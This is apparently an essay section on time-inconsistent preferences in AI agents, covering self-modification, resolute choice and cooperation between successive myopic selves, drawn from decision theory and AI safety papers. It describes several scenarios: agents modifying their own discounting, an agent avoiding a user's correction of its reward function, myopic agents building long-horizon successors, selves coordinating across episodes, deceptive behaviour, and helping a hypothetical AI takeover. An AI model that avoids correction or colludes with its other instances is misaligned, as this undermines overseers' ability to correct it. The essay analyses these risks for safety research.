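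The last reason is that freezing requires a clock. Under relativity, less time passes for a traveller moving close to the speed of light. If an AI sent a copy of itself to another star, the copy might come back with m = 9 while the original had reached m = 99. Offered 95 now or 100 at the next step, the copy would take the 95 and the original would wait. A later self that was only partly bound might travel to change its own count. Developers could cause the same problem by pausing an AI, copying it or restoring it from an old version. An agent could avoid much of this by tying its weights to calendar dates, if it can find out the date.

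None of the six reasons gives an agent with inconsistent preferences a lasting motive to stay as it is. They are obstacles, drawbacks and delays, and more capable agents would probably find most of them easier to overcome. Other things being equal, we should expect a sophisticated hyperbolic agent to modify itself if it can do so easily.

### What the theorems assume

This seems to contradict a well-known argument in AI safety. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and also chooses the policy or the utility function (the measure of how good outcomes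 are) that it will use at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent.

- A hedonistic agent judges each future by the utility function it will have then. It gives itself one that assigns the maximum score to everything. A chess program of this kind that found a way to edit its own goal would stop caring about chess.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if it had not modified itself. It is indifferent to modifications, so it may damage itself by accident.
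- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how a modification would change its later actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that, if it starts with an optimal policy, then every policy it changes to will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function.

The realistic chess program would leave its goal alone, since a later self that got full marks for any move would win fewer games.

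An ignorant agent resembles a naive one, and a realistic agent resembles a sophisticated one that can rewrite itself. But Everitt and colleagues give all three of their agents a constant discount factor. Unless something changes its utility function, a later self in their model already wants what the first self wants, so the first self has nothing to correct. With hyperbolic discounting, a realistic agent that has the same foresight and still judges by its present preferences can decide to modify itself. At the gym door, it sees that an unmodified next self would go home and a frozen one would exercise. By its present weights, freezing is worth +1 and the best alternative is worth 0, so it changes its discounting to preserve what it wants now. Omohundro's argument still holds in the sense that later actions serve the first self's goals, but it no longer implies that the agent will leave its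 own preferences unchanged.

An earlier result has the same limit. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proved that an agent which modifies itself only for a strict improvement will not change its utility function or its temporal discount. Hibbard had first replaced a general discount function with a constant factor to keep the equations simple, so the proof covers only agents that had no reason to change their discounting.

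Foresight also affects whether an agent lets people correct it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a small simulated world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function wrongly favours rocks, but a user will correct the function if the agent passes a certain square. An agent that takes into account that its aims would change avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if its present aims would control all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds as intended. The naivety that leads to procrastination makes this agent easier to correct, but it also means the agent would not protect its reward function from accidents.

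Many learning systems do not meet the conditions of these theorems. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that model-free systems, which learn what actions score well without predicting what will follow, do not evaluate future scenarios by their present goals. Some common algorithms, such as Q-learning, also do not predict how a modification would affect their later behaviour.

Even a system that satisfies the conditions almost perfectly may not be safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that are slightly imperfect in one of several ways. If an agent has a somewhat wrong utility function, a wrong picture of the world or a wrong discount factor, but otherwise chooses perfectly, self-modification does not make it worse over time. (A wrong factor here is still a constant one, so this result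 does not cover hyperbolic agents.) The danger comes from imperfect choice. Suppose an agent's choices can cost it up to ε in total discounted value, counted from the start. A loss of L at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) · L at the start, so the agent may accept a modification that later costs it as much as

ε/γ^(t−1),

up to the most it could lose, which is 1/(1 − γ) when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

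With ε = 0.01, this limit allows the agent to lose everything that remains by step 67 if γ = 0.9, and by step 9 if γ = 0.5. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases. But the more short-sighted the agent is, the sooner a small lapse can ruin its later selves. If γ is exactly zero, even a perfect optimiser could ruin its next self completely and lose nothing by its present weights.

### Indifference to successors

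For the same reason, a strictly myopic agent would not refuse to build a successor with a long horizon. Suppose that on Monday the agent can create a helper that will add 0.01 to Monday's reward and, from Tuesday on, pursue its own goals over decades. Monday's self compares 0.01 with 0 and builds the helper. A helper with lasting goals might even be more useful to Monday's self, since it could work hard on Monday in the hope that people will keep it running.

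A frozen hyperbolic agent cares about the distant future and wants later decisions to reflect its own weights, so it would resist creating a powerful successor with other aims. A strictly myopic agent lacks this reason to be careful, but a little concern for the future would supply one. An agent that gave the next episode a weight of 0.001 would refuse to build the helper if it expected to lose more than 10 units of reward in that episode. This concern would protect only the agent's own later reward, so the agent would still build a helper that harmed people without affecting that reward.

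In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a system that reasons about the long-term consequences of its actions but does not choose actions for the sake of those consequences. Its developers would have to ensure, among other things, that it does not want to turn itself into a different sort of agent and that it does not start up other agents.

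Small incentives can also work in the developers' favour. If a gain of 0.01 would make a strictly myopic agent build the helper, a penalty of 0.02 in the same episode would stop it. But the penalty has to affect Monday's reward, so someone must notice the helper before Monday's score is final, and the agent must expect them to.

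## Can an agent keep to a plan without binding itself, and should it?

An agent binds itself by changing what its later self can do or what that self wants. A resolute agent changes neither. When the time comes to act, it carries out its plan because it adopted that plan, even though it is free to do something else and would now prefer to.

The philosopher Edward McClennen worked out the idea of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he distinguishes two readings of the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. In one, the Sirens overpower Ulysses' will, as an addictive drug might. In the other, Ulysses stays in control of himself, but his preferences change and he reconsiders his plans at every moment. Resoluteness is a remedy only for this constant reconsidering.

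### What the selves can gain

In the earlier example, an agent has a free ticket to one of four weekly films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and gives every later date half weight. If it is sophisticated and cannot bind itself, it sees the first film, because each self expects the next one to use the ticket. If a friend offered to hold the ticket until the fourth Saturday for a fee of 1, due that day, the sophisticated agent would accept. A resolute agent would see the best film without the friend's help.

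| Self | Worth of seeing the first film | Worth if the friend holds the ticket | Worth of waiting unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Second | 0 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Third | 0 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Fourth | 0 | 12 | 13 |

Every self does best if the agent waits unaided. McClennen argues that binding typically has drawbacks of this kind, and not only financial ones. It takes away freedom and flexibility, so Ulysses can do nothing about a mutiny while he is tied to the mast. A resolute agent keeps to its plan only while events turn out as it expected, and may drop the plan if it learns something new. Like a frozen agent, it therefore needs no list of exceptions.

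This argument has limits, as the gym example shows. A sophisticated gym-goer that cannot bind itself goes home at once, which is worth 0 to both selves. A resolute one buys the membership and exercises, which is worth +1 to the first self and −1 to the second. McClennen distinguishes an agent that tyrannises over its later selves from one that cooperates with them, and defends only cooperation. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the agent must be able to defend the plan both when it makes it and when it acts on it. Exercising fails this condition because it leaves the second self worse off than going home would. The film plan meets it, at least compared with what would otherwise have happened, and so does waiting in Lattimore and Hutter's three-date game, where both selves lose if they fail to coordinate.

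It would meet the condition if the first self could have hired a trainer to force the second self to exercise, with the second self paying the fee at the gym. The second self would then be better off exercising without the trainer than exercising and paying. But the second self would have this reason to cooperate only because the first self could otherwise have forced it to exercise.

### Why keep to the plan when the time comes?

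On the third Saturday, the agent can see a film worth 8 or wait for the last film, which is worth 6.5 to it. It had planned to wait, but it is hard to see why the plan should matter now.

In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek sets out three requirements on planning that McClennen considered plausible. An agent with consistent preferences can meet all three, but when preferences shift, each kind of agent gives up a different one.

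| Condition | Which agent gives it up |
|---|---|
| A plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable while the agent carries it out | Naive |
| The agent aims at the same outcome whether it decides everything at once or step by step | Sophisticated |
| At each step, the agent chooses as it would if it faced the remaining options for the first time | Resolute |

The last condition is called separability. The economist Peter Hammond defended the idea behind it, that only the outcomes an agent can still reach should affect its choice. On the third Saturday, the agent can still see a film worth 8 today or one worth 13 next week. Its earlier plan changes neither option, so on Hammond's principle it should choose as if it had just been given the ticket.

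A defender of resoluteness might reply that the agent values keeping to its plans. If it values this at more than 1.5, it now prefers to wait and is doing what it wants. If it doesn't, the plan seems to give it no reason to wait, since the plan rested on weights the agent no longer has. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes the same difficulty for someone who plans to watch one episode of a television show in a coffee break and then comes to prefer watching a second. Resisting seems to serve this person better, but it goes against what they prefer at the time.

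McClennen offers a reason to keep to the plan that does not depend on whether the agent happens to like keeping plans, which is that separability leaves the agent worse off. The sophisticated agent misses the best film only because it is disposed to choose afresh each week. Decision theorists tell naive agents to become sophisticated because they would do better, and McClennen thinks sophisticated agents should become resolute for the same reason.

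The parallel is weaker than McClennen suggests. A naive agent has a false belief about itself, which it has reason to correct whether or not it would gain. The sophisticated agent on the third Saturday has made no such mistake, and waiting would leave it 1.5 worse off by its present weights. Verbeek also reports the philosopher David Velleman's objection that if we pick a way of choosing by asking which one succeeds best, we already rely on some way of choosing, which is what we were trying to justify. Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a way of choosing rational, and that each of the three can be acceptable in the right circumstances.

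### The toxin puzzle

A plan can be hard to keep even when preferences don't shift. In Kavka's thought experiment *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will reach your account in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

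You would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, and this preference doesn't change overnight. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You can foresee this tonight, so you expect not to drink it, and so it seems you can't intend to. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* notes wide but not universal agreement that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention just by deciding to.

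Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that a rational agent can intend to drink the toxin, because a rational agent would drink it. His first example is two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida and would gain nothing by helping in return. If this farmer always does whatever is best from that moment on, he can't sincerely promise to return the help. His neighbour, who is a good judge of sincerity, therefore doesn't help him, and both harvest alone.

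Gauthier therefore proposes that we judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the actions it makes possible, such as giving a sincere promise. An act is rational if the best way of deliberating would select it. The agent should honour a commitment only if it expects that doing so will leave it better off than if it had never made the commitment. Someone who offered $100 for an object that the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100, provided the object is worth that much to them. But someone who promised to attend an unimportant meeting, forgetting that they needed the time to prepare for a crucial interview, should break the promise.

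This test rules out some commitments that would be good bets. Suppose that exchanging help gives the farmer 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while harvesting alone gives him 5. A promise to help in either case is worth 6.4 in advance. But the farmer would break it in the unlucky case, because 0 is less than 5, so he can't sincerely make it. If the neighbour will accept nothing less, the farmer gets 5. Gauthier lets an agent take more risks by adopting a general policy, which is judged by comparing its overall results with those of having no policy. But he concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that a life goes best as judged from every moment.

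Gauthier sets aside cases in which the agent's values change, but his test is easy to apply to successive selves. On the third Saturday, waiting is worth 6.5. Without a plan, the agent would have used the ticket on the first film, leaving the third self with 0, so the plan passes, and it benefits every self. At the gym, exercising is worth −1 to the second self, while never having bought the membership would have been worth 0. That plan fails because it benefits the first self at the second's expense.

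Derek Parfit denied that a useful disposition makes the acts it leads to rational. Parfit (2001) imagines someone who has, for good reasons, become disposed to ignore threats, and who then faces a threat that will kill both them and the threatener if they ignore it. Gauthier once held that ignoring it would still be rational. He later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. This deals with the fatal threat but not with Parfit's general point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* retells another of Parfit's cases, in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. His ravings are still irrational, even though it was rational to take the drug.

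Gauthier could answer that the drugged man isn't deliberating, whereas the farmer who returns the favour is. But this difference does not give the farmer a further reason to help once his own crops are in. Gauthier's argument is more convincing as a case for becoming the kind of agent that keeps commitments, especially when others can tell what kind of agent one is, than as a case for drinking a toxin when doing so can no longer earn any money.

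### Regret, resolve and adjustment

Michael Bratman defends a more limited resoluteness, which applies to temptation but not to the toxin puzzle. His *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005) considers someone who values both pleasant dinners and productive work afterwards, but who during dinner may prefer a second glass of wine that will spoil the evening's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman holds that a planner should take seriously how it will see things when the plan is over and, other things being equal, should not depart from the plan if it will regret doing so. This principle tells the diner to refuse the second glass, which they will regret, but it doesn't tell someone who has received the million to drink the toxin, because they won't regret leaving it.

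This matches most people's intuitions about both cases, but it is harder to apply to the models of discounting, which give past dates no weight. To say whether the agent will regret going home from the gym, we have to decide how its last self weighs past effort. If the last self ignores past effort, it will regret that an earlier self declined to make any sacrifice that would have benefited it, however large. Bratman allows that regret can be misguided, so the condition has exceptions, but then we need something other than regret to identify them.

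The condition also needs a reason why the present self should defer to a later one. In more recent work, Bratman suggests that when rationality calls for keeping to a plan, the agent may also be under rational pressure to change its present preferences. This partly accepts Hammond's principle, since an agent that has changed its preferences no longer acts against them by keeping to the plan.

Bratman treats both his view and McClennen's as forms of two-tier consequentialism, in which consequences justify plans and plans guide acts. He restricts his own version to avoid "rule-worship", or following a rule even when breaking it would plainly be better. He thinks the restricted version is right for reflective planning agents like us, but conjectures that McClennen's unrestricted version may be more suitable for designing an AI planner with limited resources. Such a planner has a practical reason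 to keep to its plans because replanning uses computation.

Richard Holton argues that an agent can keep to a plan by not reconsidering it. He defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to withstand desires the agent expects to have later, and weakness of will as revising a resolution too readily. He thinks it can be rational not to reconsider, even if the agent would change their mind if they did. The agent with the ticket would then not compare 8 with 6.5 on the third Saturday. *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (Cohen and Handfield, 2010) similarly treats resolve as a distinct rational capacity to maintain one's intentions.

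Holton's account describes human willpower well, since people often keep a resolution by refusing to think about it, and temptation can distort their judgement if they reconsider. It is less helpful for an agent that has already compared keeping the plan with abandoning it. A program that recalculates its best action at every step makes this comparison automatically, so it would need a rule against recalculating to be resolute in Holton's way. If an earlier self installed that rule and later selves can't remove it, the agent has bound itself.

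Wlodek Rabinowicz combines sophistication with resoluteness in what he calls wise choice. A wise agent looks ahead and adopts only plans that it will carry out, but it also recognises that adopting a plan may change what it later prefers. Verbeek explains that a plan is performable, in Rabinowicz's sense, if the agent will have no reason to abandon it after starting it.

In the film example, suppose that adopting a plan adds a fixed amount to the value of keeping to it. If the amount is 2, waiting on the third Saturday is worth 8.5, more than the 8 available at once, so the plan is performable and the agent adopts it. If the amount is 1.25, waiting is worth only 7.75, so the agent foresees that it would give in and rejects the plan. It can still adopt a plan to see the third film, which the first self values at 4, more than the 3 for the first film. On the second Saturday, waiting for the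 third film is worth 4 + 1.25 = 5.25, more than the 5 available at once, so this plan is performable.

Wise choice answers the objection completely, because the agent never acts against its present preferences. It gives up separability, since a past decision now affects those preferences, and the requirement that an agent should aim at the same outcome however its choices are spread over time. But it doesn't show that an agent's preferences ought to adjust to its plans. If they don't, wise choice is the same as sophisticated choice. An agent that deliberately arranged the adjustment would be doing something close to freezing, which produces resolute behaviour by changing preferences.

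### Do the selves owe one another consistency?

All these replies assume that something has gone wrong when an agent abandons a plan. Parfit gave reasons to doubt this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He defended the present-aim theory, which holds that an agent has most reason to do whatever best achieves the aims it has now. Its main rival, the self-interest theory, tells people to care equally about every part of their own lives but allows them to be indifferent to other people. Parfit argued that this combination is unstable. If a reason can have force for only one person, it is unclear why it could not have force at only one time. The self in the gym can ask why it should serve the priorities of the self at the door, just as a person can ask why they should serve a neighbour's aims. Parfit did suggest, though, that great imprudence towards one's later self could be morally wrong in the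 same way as harming someone else.

Brian Hedden goes further in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), where he argues that standards of rationality apply to an agent at one moment, and never to how its attitudes fit together over time. When an agent decides what to do, its beliefs about its own past and future attitudes should play the same role as its beliefs about other people's. An advantage of this view is that we can say what someone should do now without first deciding who counts as the same person over time, which is difficult when one person divides into two.

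The usual argument against this view is that agents with inconsistent preferences predictably lose money. Take a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day. On Monday, a trader offers it a contract to pay $60 on Friday and receive $100 on Saturday. On Friday, the trader will offer it $55 immediately in exchange for $105 on Saturday.

| Contracts signed | Total cash | Worth to Monday's self | Worth to Friday's self |
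|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday's only | +$40 | +4.67 | −10 |
| Friday's only | −$50 | −6.5 | +2.5 |
| Both | −$10 | −1.83 | −7.5 |

Each self does better by signing its own contract, whatever the other does. A sophisticated agent therefore signs both and loses $10, although both selves would have preferred to sign neither.

McClennen would regard this as one agent failing to serve its own interests. Hedden compares such losses to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for them and both end up worse off. We don't usually call either prisoner irrational, and Hedden thinks we shouldn't call either self irrational. The comparison is fair in this example because neither self can control the other or sign a contract with it. Whether the two selves are really two agents remains in dispute.

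One reason to judge the extended agent instead is that deliberation takes time, so a truly momentary self could not decide anything. A supporter of Hedden can allow each self a few seconds, but larger projects take much longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman about writing a book. No single moment of work is necessary to finish it, and at many moments the writer would rather do something else, but a writer who always gave in would never finish. Whether this person is writing a book depends on what they do over months, so it seems natural to judge their conduct over months.

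Tenenbaum and Raffman think agents don't have to follow a fixed plan. A writer, for example, only has to set aside the momentary preference often enough, at whatever times. Chrisoula Andreou, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, takes an intermediate position. She thinks rationality requires agents to avoid defeating their own purposes, and gives their earlier intentions special authority only when that is necessary to avoid doing so.

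We can predict an agent's behaviour without settling this dispute. Hedden can agree that a resolute agent would have kept its $10, and McClennen can agree that many agents are not resolute. They disagree about whether an agent that signed both contracts would find a mistake if it then examined its own reasoning.

### What a resolute agent has to remember

A resolute agent must remember its plan to carry it out, a point *McClennen on Resolute Choice* makes about people. It must also know how much time has passed since it made the plan, because what it should do in a given situation may depend on when it gets there, as Skalse and Abate proved.

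In the earlier example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 can take 16 immediately or 30 one step later. A resolute agent with these preferences takes the 16 if it makes its plan when it faces the choice, but if it made its plan one step earlier, it planned to wait for the 30 and does so.

Skalse and Abate accordingly include the current time in the table of scores from which a resolute agent chooses its actions. A program could instead store its whole plan, with an action for every possible history, but if each step can have three outcomes, there are 59,049 possible histories after ten steps. It is much easier to store the original weights and the number of steps since the start, and to recalculate the best action from those. If the program loses count and treats the current step as the first, it makes a new plan using its present weights, as a naive agent does.

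With some discount functions, the agent has less to remember. An exponential discounter doesn't need to track time, because it always weights the next step γ times as much as the present one. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter only needs to know whether it is still at its first step, since its original plan discounts exponentially from the second step onwards. An agent with a sliding horizon needs to count steps until it reaches the end of the first self's horizon, after which the plan no longer constrains it.

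Under strict episode myopia, the plan doesn't restrict what the agent does after the first episode. Monday's self is indifferent to what the agent does on Tuesday, so anything it does then, including whatever Tuesday's self prefers, is consistent with Skalse and Abate's definition of a resolute policy.

The toxin puzzle is an exception, because a reward on Monday can depend on what the agent intends to do on Tuesday. If the billionaire paid Monday's self for intending to drink on Tuesday, Monday's best plan would include drinking. A resolute agent would then make itself ill on Tuesday for a reward that Tuesday's self does not value.

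## Could successive selves merge into one long-horizon agent?

When an agent binds its later selves, or keeps resolutely to an old plan, one self's preferences govern what the others do. Successive selves might instead merge by adopting a shared objective that gives weight to each of them. If strictly myopic selves merged this way, they would behave like a single agent planning over many episodes, even though each cared only about its own episode.

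### One against ten

In the button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, a self that presses the button gains 1 and its successor loses 10. If every self presses it, the first gets +1 and each later one gets 1 − 10 = −9. If nobody presses it, each self gets 0, so all of them except the first would be better off by 9.

A causal reasoner still presses, since its predecessor has already acted, but an evidential reasoner treats its own choice as evidence about what the predecessor did. Suppose the evidential reasoner thinks the predecessor pressed with probability p if it presses too, and with probability q if it refrains. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10q, so it refrains whenever p − q exceeds 0.1.

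Selves that only loosely resemble one another can meet this condition. Suppose they all reach the same conclusion, which is equally likely to be pressing or refraining, and each self independently acts against it a third of the time. Then p is 5/9 and q is 4/9, and the difference of 1/9 is enough for the self to refrain.

Xu and Hubinger call this superrationality, which means cooperating because others who reason the same way will probably reach the same conclusion. They also describe it as a deal in which each self refrains if and only if its predecessor did. Nobody could enforce this deal, because a self that presses in response to its predecessor's pressing hurts its successor, while the predecessor keeps its gain. The cooperation therefore depends entirely on the resemblance between the selves.

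The same calculation works for more delayed effects. If the button took 10 from the episode after next, a self would ask what its choice suggested about the self two episodes back. If all the selves face the same choice, a strictly myopic evidential reasoner acts as if it gave a reward n episodes away a weight of p − q, where p and q now refer to the self n episodes earlier. If the selves reason identically, every weight is 1, and the agent acts to maximize total reward across all episodes. If p − q shrinks by a tenth of its value with each episode of distance, the agent acts like an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9.

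### The first in the row

One self has to start this cooperation, and it gains nothing by doing so. Imagine an AI that cares only about how many stamps it collects today. If it spends an hour writing to dealers, it collects one fewer stamp today and ten more tomorrow. If each day's collector writes the letters because it expects that the previous day's collector did the same, the first ends up one stamp worse off and every later one ends up nine stamps better off.

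If the first collector knows that it is the first, it won't write the letters. If the second knows this, it has no reason to write any either, and the same goes for every collector after it. The chain can start only if the first collector is unsure of its position. Assuming that any earlier collector would have reasoned as it does, it writes the letters if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that an earlier collector existed. A newly started AI system might find it hard to be 90% sure that no earlier version of it ran.

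Cooperation of this kind also requires some ignorance about what the earlier selves did. Once an evidential reasoner has read a log showing whether its predecessor pressed the button, its own choice gives it no further evidence about that, so it presses. Developers could therefore discourage evidential cooperation by giving each self an accurate record of the previous episode. This would not work on an agent that follows an updateless decision theory. Such an agent selects the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation, so it could still refrain after reading the log.

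### Not knowing which self one is

Even a causal reasoner may refrain from pressing the button if it doesn't know its place in the sequence. Xu and Hubinger change the button so that pressing it takes 10 from every self after step 1,000. A self that presses at step 1,200 would therefore hurt itself. If a self doesn't know its step, pressing is worth 1 − 10P, where P is the probability that it is already past step 1,000, so it refrains if P is more than one tenth. It would press if it thought it was equally likely to be at any of the first 1,100 steps, but not if the range were 1,200 steps.

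A second example has two myopic players, Alice and Bob. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each loses 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Defecting never does worse than cooperating and sometimes does better. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the players' actions will be swapped. When one cooperates and the other defects, each is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 1, for an average of 0.5.

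| Alice's choice | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defect | 0.5 | −1 |

Alice and Bob now each do better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Xu and Hubinger compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people would choose fair rules for a society because they don't know what position they will have in it.

According to Xu and Hubinger, a myopic AI that is unsure whether it is in training or in use might behave deceptively because it could already be the self that benefits. Redwood Research mentions a more speculative possibility, which it credits to Carlsmith. A myopic AI might believe that it is in a simulation run by a future AI that has seized power, and that this AI rewards its simulated predecessors for helping it do so. The myopic AI would then work towards the takeover to get reward in its current episode.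 A self could use a clock or calendar to work out which step it is at, but not to rule out a simulation, since the simulator could fake either one.

### Deferring to a past self

Another of Xu and Hubinger's examples has two buttons. STOP gives the current self +1 and ends the sequence. DEFERENCE gives the current self -1 and the previous self +10. A self that expects nothing from a successor seems to do better by pressing STOP, since it already exists and gains nothing by helping the previous self.

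But its predecessor also had a choice. It would have got 1 by pressing STOP. If it pressed DEFERENCE and let a successor exist, it would have lost 1 but gained 10 if that successor deferred in turn, for a total of 9. A predecessor that could predict its successor's choice would therefore let the successor exist only if it was going to defer. The current self might even be a simulation that its predecessor is running to make this prediction. In that case, pressing STOP would prevent the real successor from existing.

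This is a version of counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent is asked to pay because doing so would have benefited it had things turned out differently. Xu and Hubinger point out that the predecessor doesn't need a full simulation, since it may be able to predict its successor's behavior by ordinary reasoning. They worry that a system in use might wonder whether it would exist if it were not loyal to its past versions, and decide to pursue some of their aims, especially if it gave up little by doing so.

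This argument can persuade a self that certainly exists only if the self judges its choice as a policy that its predecessor could foresee. The self must also care whether it comes into existence, which strict episode myopia doesn't require. A self that cares only about how much reward it gets if it exists could accept every step of the argument and still press STOP.

### Personal rules

Selves can also cooperate without any unusual decision theory if later selves can reward or punish earlier ones. The psychologist George Ainslie observed that people control themselves with private rules, such as never eating dessert, and treat one lapse as a sign that more will follow. *Poverty and Self-Control* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 2013) models such rules as equilibria of the game between selves. Most earlier work on that game considered only selves that respond to their present circumstances, such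 as how much money they have, but this paper lets them respond to everything the earlier selves did.

To see how a rule can support itself, suppose that an agent can exercise every day, and that each session lowers its utility by 16 that day and raises it by 30 the next. The agent discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Exercising today is worth −16 + 0.45 × 30 = −2.5, so the agent would skip it if it considered only today's session. From today's perspective, exercising tomorrow is worth −7.2 + 12.15 = 4.95. Each self would therefore rather skip exercise but wants all later selves to do it.

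Now suppose the agent's rule is to exercise every day, but if it ever skips a day, to take the next day off too and then start again. If it skipped today, it would gain 2.5 but lose tomorrow's session, which is worth 4.95. It therefore exercises, and so does every later self.

A rule like this works only if the later selves would carry out the punishment. Here they would do so gladly, because the self that takes the extra day off avoids a session it values at −2.5. Bernheim and colleagues prove that the worst credible punishment in their model of saving has the same structure. After a lapse, the agent spends heavily for one period and then returns to the best path it can sustain, or to one nearly as good. The self that lapses dreads this spending because it lies in the future, but the later self is willing to carry it out because it enjoys spending in the present.

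Whether any personal rule works can depend on the agent's wealth. Bernheim and colleagues assume that people can't borrow against all their future income. In one of their simulations, with a 30% return on savings, β = 0.4 and δ = 0.8, every equilibrium uses up the agent's savings if wealth starts below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, a personal rule can keep wealth growing. They prove that the same pattern holds whenever self-control is possible at some levels of wealth but not at others. Rich and poor people have the same preferences in this model, but the threat of a spending spree is weaker for someone who has little to spend.

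Binding future selves can weaken such personal rules. If an agent locks most of its savings in an account, a lapse can do only limited damage, so the threat of a lapse is a weaker deterrent. Bernheim and colleagues therefore expect that some people who want to save will refuse a locked account. They suggest locking savings only until the saver reaches a target, by which time a personal rule may be enough to keep them saving.

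Incentives make this cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. Never exercising is also an equilibrium in the gym example. If the later selves will skip whatever happens, today's session is worth −2.5, so the agent skips it too. A known last day also makes the rule fail. The last self will skip because no later self can punish it, so the self before it has nothing to lose by skipping, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier self. Bernheim and colleagues mention several ways to avoid this collapse. In one, the chance of continuing keeps falling but never reaches zero.

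Personal rules require later selves to know what earlier selves did, whereas evidential cooperation works best when they don't. A personal rule therefore needs a log of earlier selves' actions, but the same log would make an evidential reasoner press the button.

### Overlapping lives

Economists have studied how people with limited careers cooperate in a firm that can outlast them all. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that people with finite lives cooperate more in an organisation that lasts for ever than a model of a single encounter would predict. A worker close to retirement has little reason to make an effort, but a younger colleague has more, because they can still lose the later benefits of belonging to the firm. Cremer also found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping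 Generations of Players*, proved that such an organisation can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome if its members live long enough and overlap for long enough.

People at different ages can also gain by trading. Suppose a firm always has one younger and one older worker and can pay one bonus of 1 in each half of a career. Each worker values a bonus in the second half of their career half as much as one in the first. If the two always split the bonus, a career is worth 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If the younger one always takes it, a career is worth 1. Kim and Morooka (2023), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, work out all the payoffs that such trades make possible when each generation follows the same pattern. They find that the set of possible payoffs expands as people discount the future more heavily, because a loss late in one person's career then counts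 for less than a gain early in another's. If nobody discounts the future, there is no gain from trading.

Kim and Morooka's result shows what people could obtain under an arrangement, but not that they would keep to it. In the bonus example, the older worker has to go without a bonus at the end of a career, when nobody can reward them for it afterward. Heavy discounting makes people prefer to take rewards early, but it is easier to hold them to an arrangement when their rewards come late.

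Selves with a sliding horizon overlap in a similar way. Each acts at only one step but also cares about the later steps within its horizon, when its successors act. Suppose the horizon is H = 2 and a button adds 1 now but takes 10 two steps later, just outside the horizon. Acting independently, every self presses the button. Suppose each self can also collect a prize of 5, either immediately or one step later. It is indifferent between the two dates because both fall within its horizon and count equally. Its predecessor prefers the earlier date because only that one falls within the predecessor's horizon.

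The selves could then follow a rule under which each leaves the button alone, and collects its prize immediately if its predecessor kept the rule and late if it didn't. A self that pressed the button would gain 1 but lose the 5 it gets when its successor collects immediately. A self that didn't punish a rule-breaker by collecting late would also lose 5, because its own successor would punish it. Every self therefore keeps the rule and leaves the button alone, even though none of them cares about the date on which the damage would occur.

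This arrangement fails when each self has a horizon of one step. A strictly myopic self has already received everything it values before its successor acts, so it is indifferent to whether the successor collects a prize early, late or never. It is also indifferent to any other reward or punishment that comes after the episode. A personal rule can restrain a strictly myopic causal reasoner only if something in a later episode can change the score of an earlier one.

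Developers might create such a connection on purpose. *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 proposal from Redwood Research, describes a way to get long-range forecasts from models that care only about rewards they will receive soon. Each model predicts its own forecast at the next step and is scored against that forecast. Only the last forecast is scored against what actually happened. If a question will be settled in ten years and forecasts are made once a year, no forecaster waits more than a year for its score. The last forecaster does best by predicting the truth, so the one before it does best by predicting that prediction, and so on back to the first. The whole chain then serves to predict a distant outcome, though only the last forecaster is rewarded for predicting it correctly.

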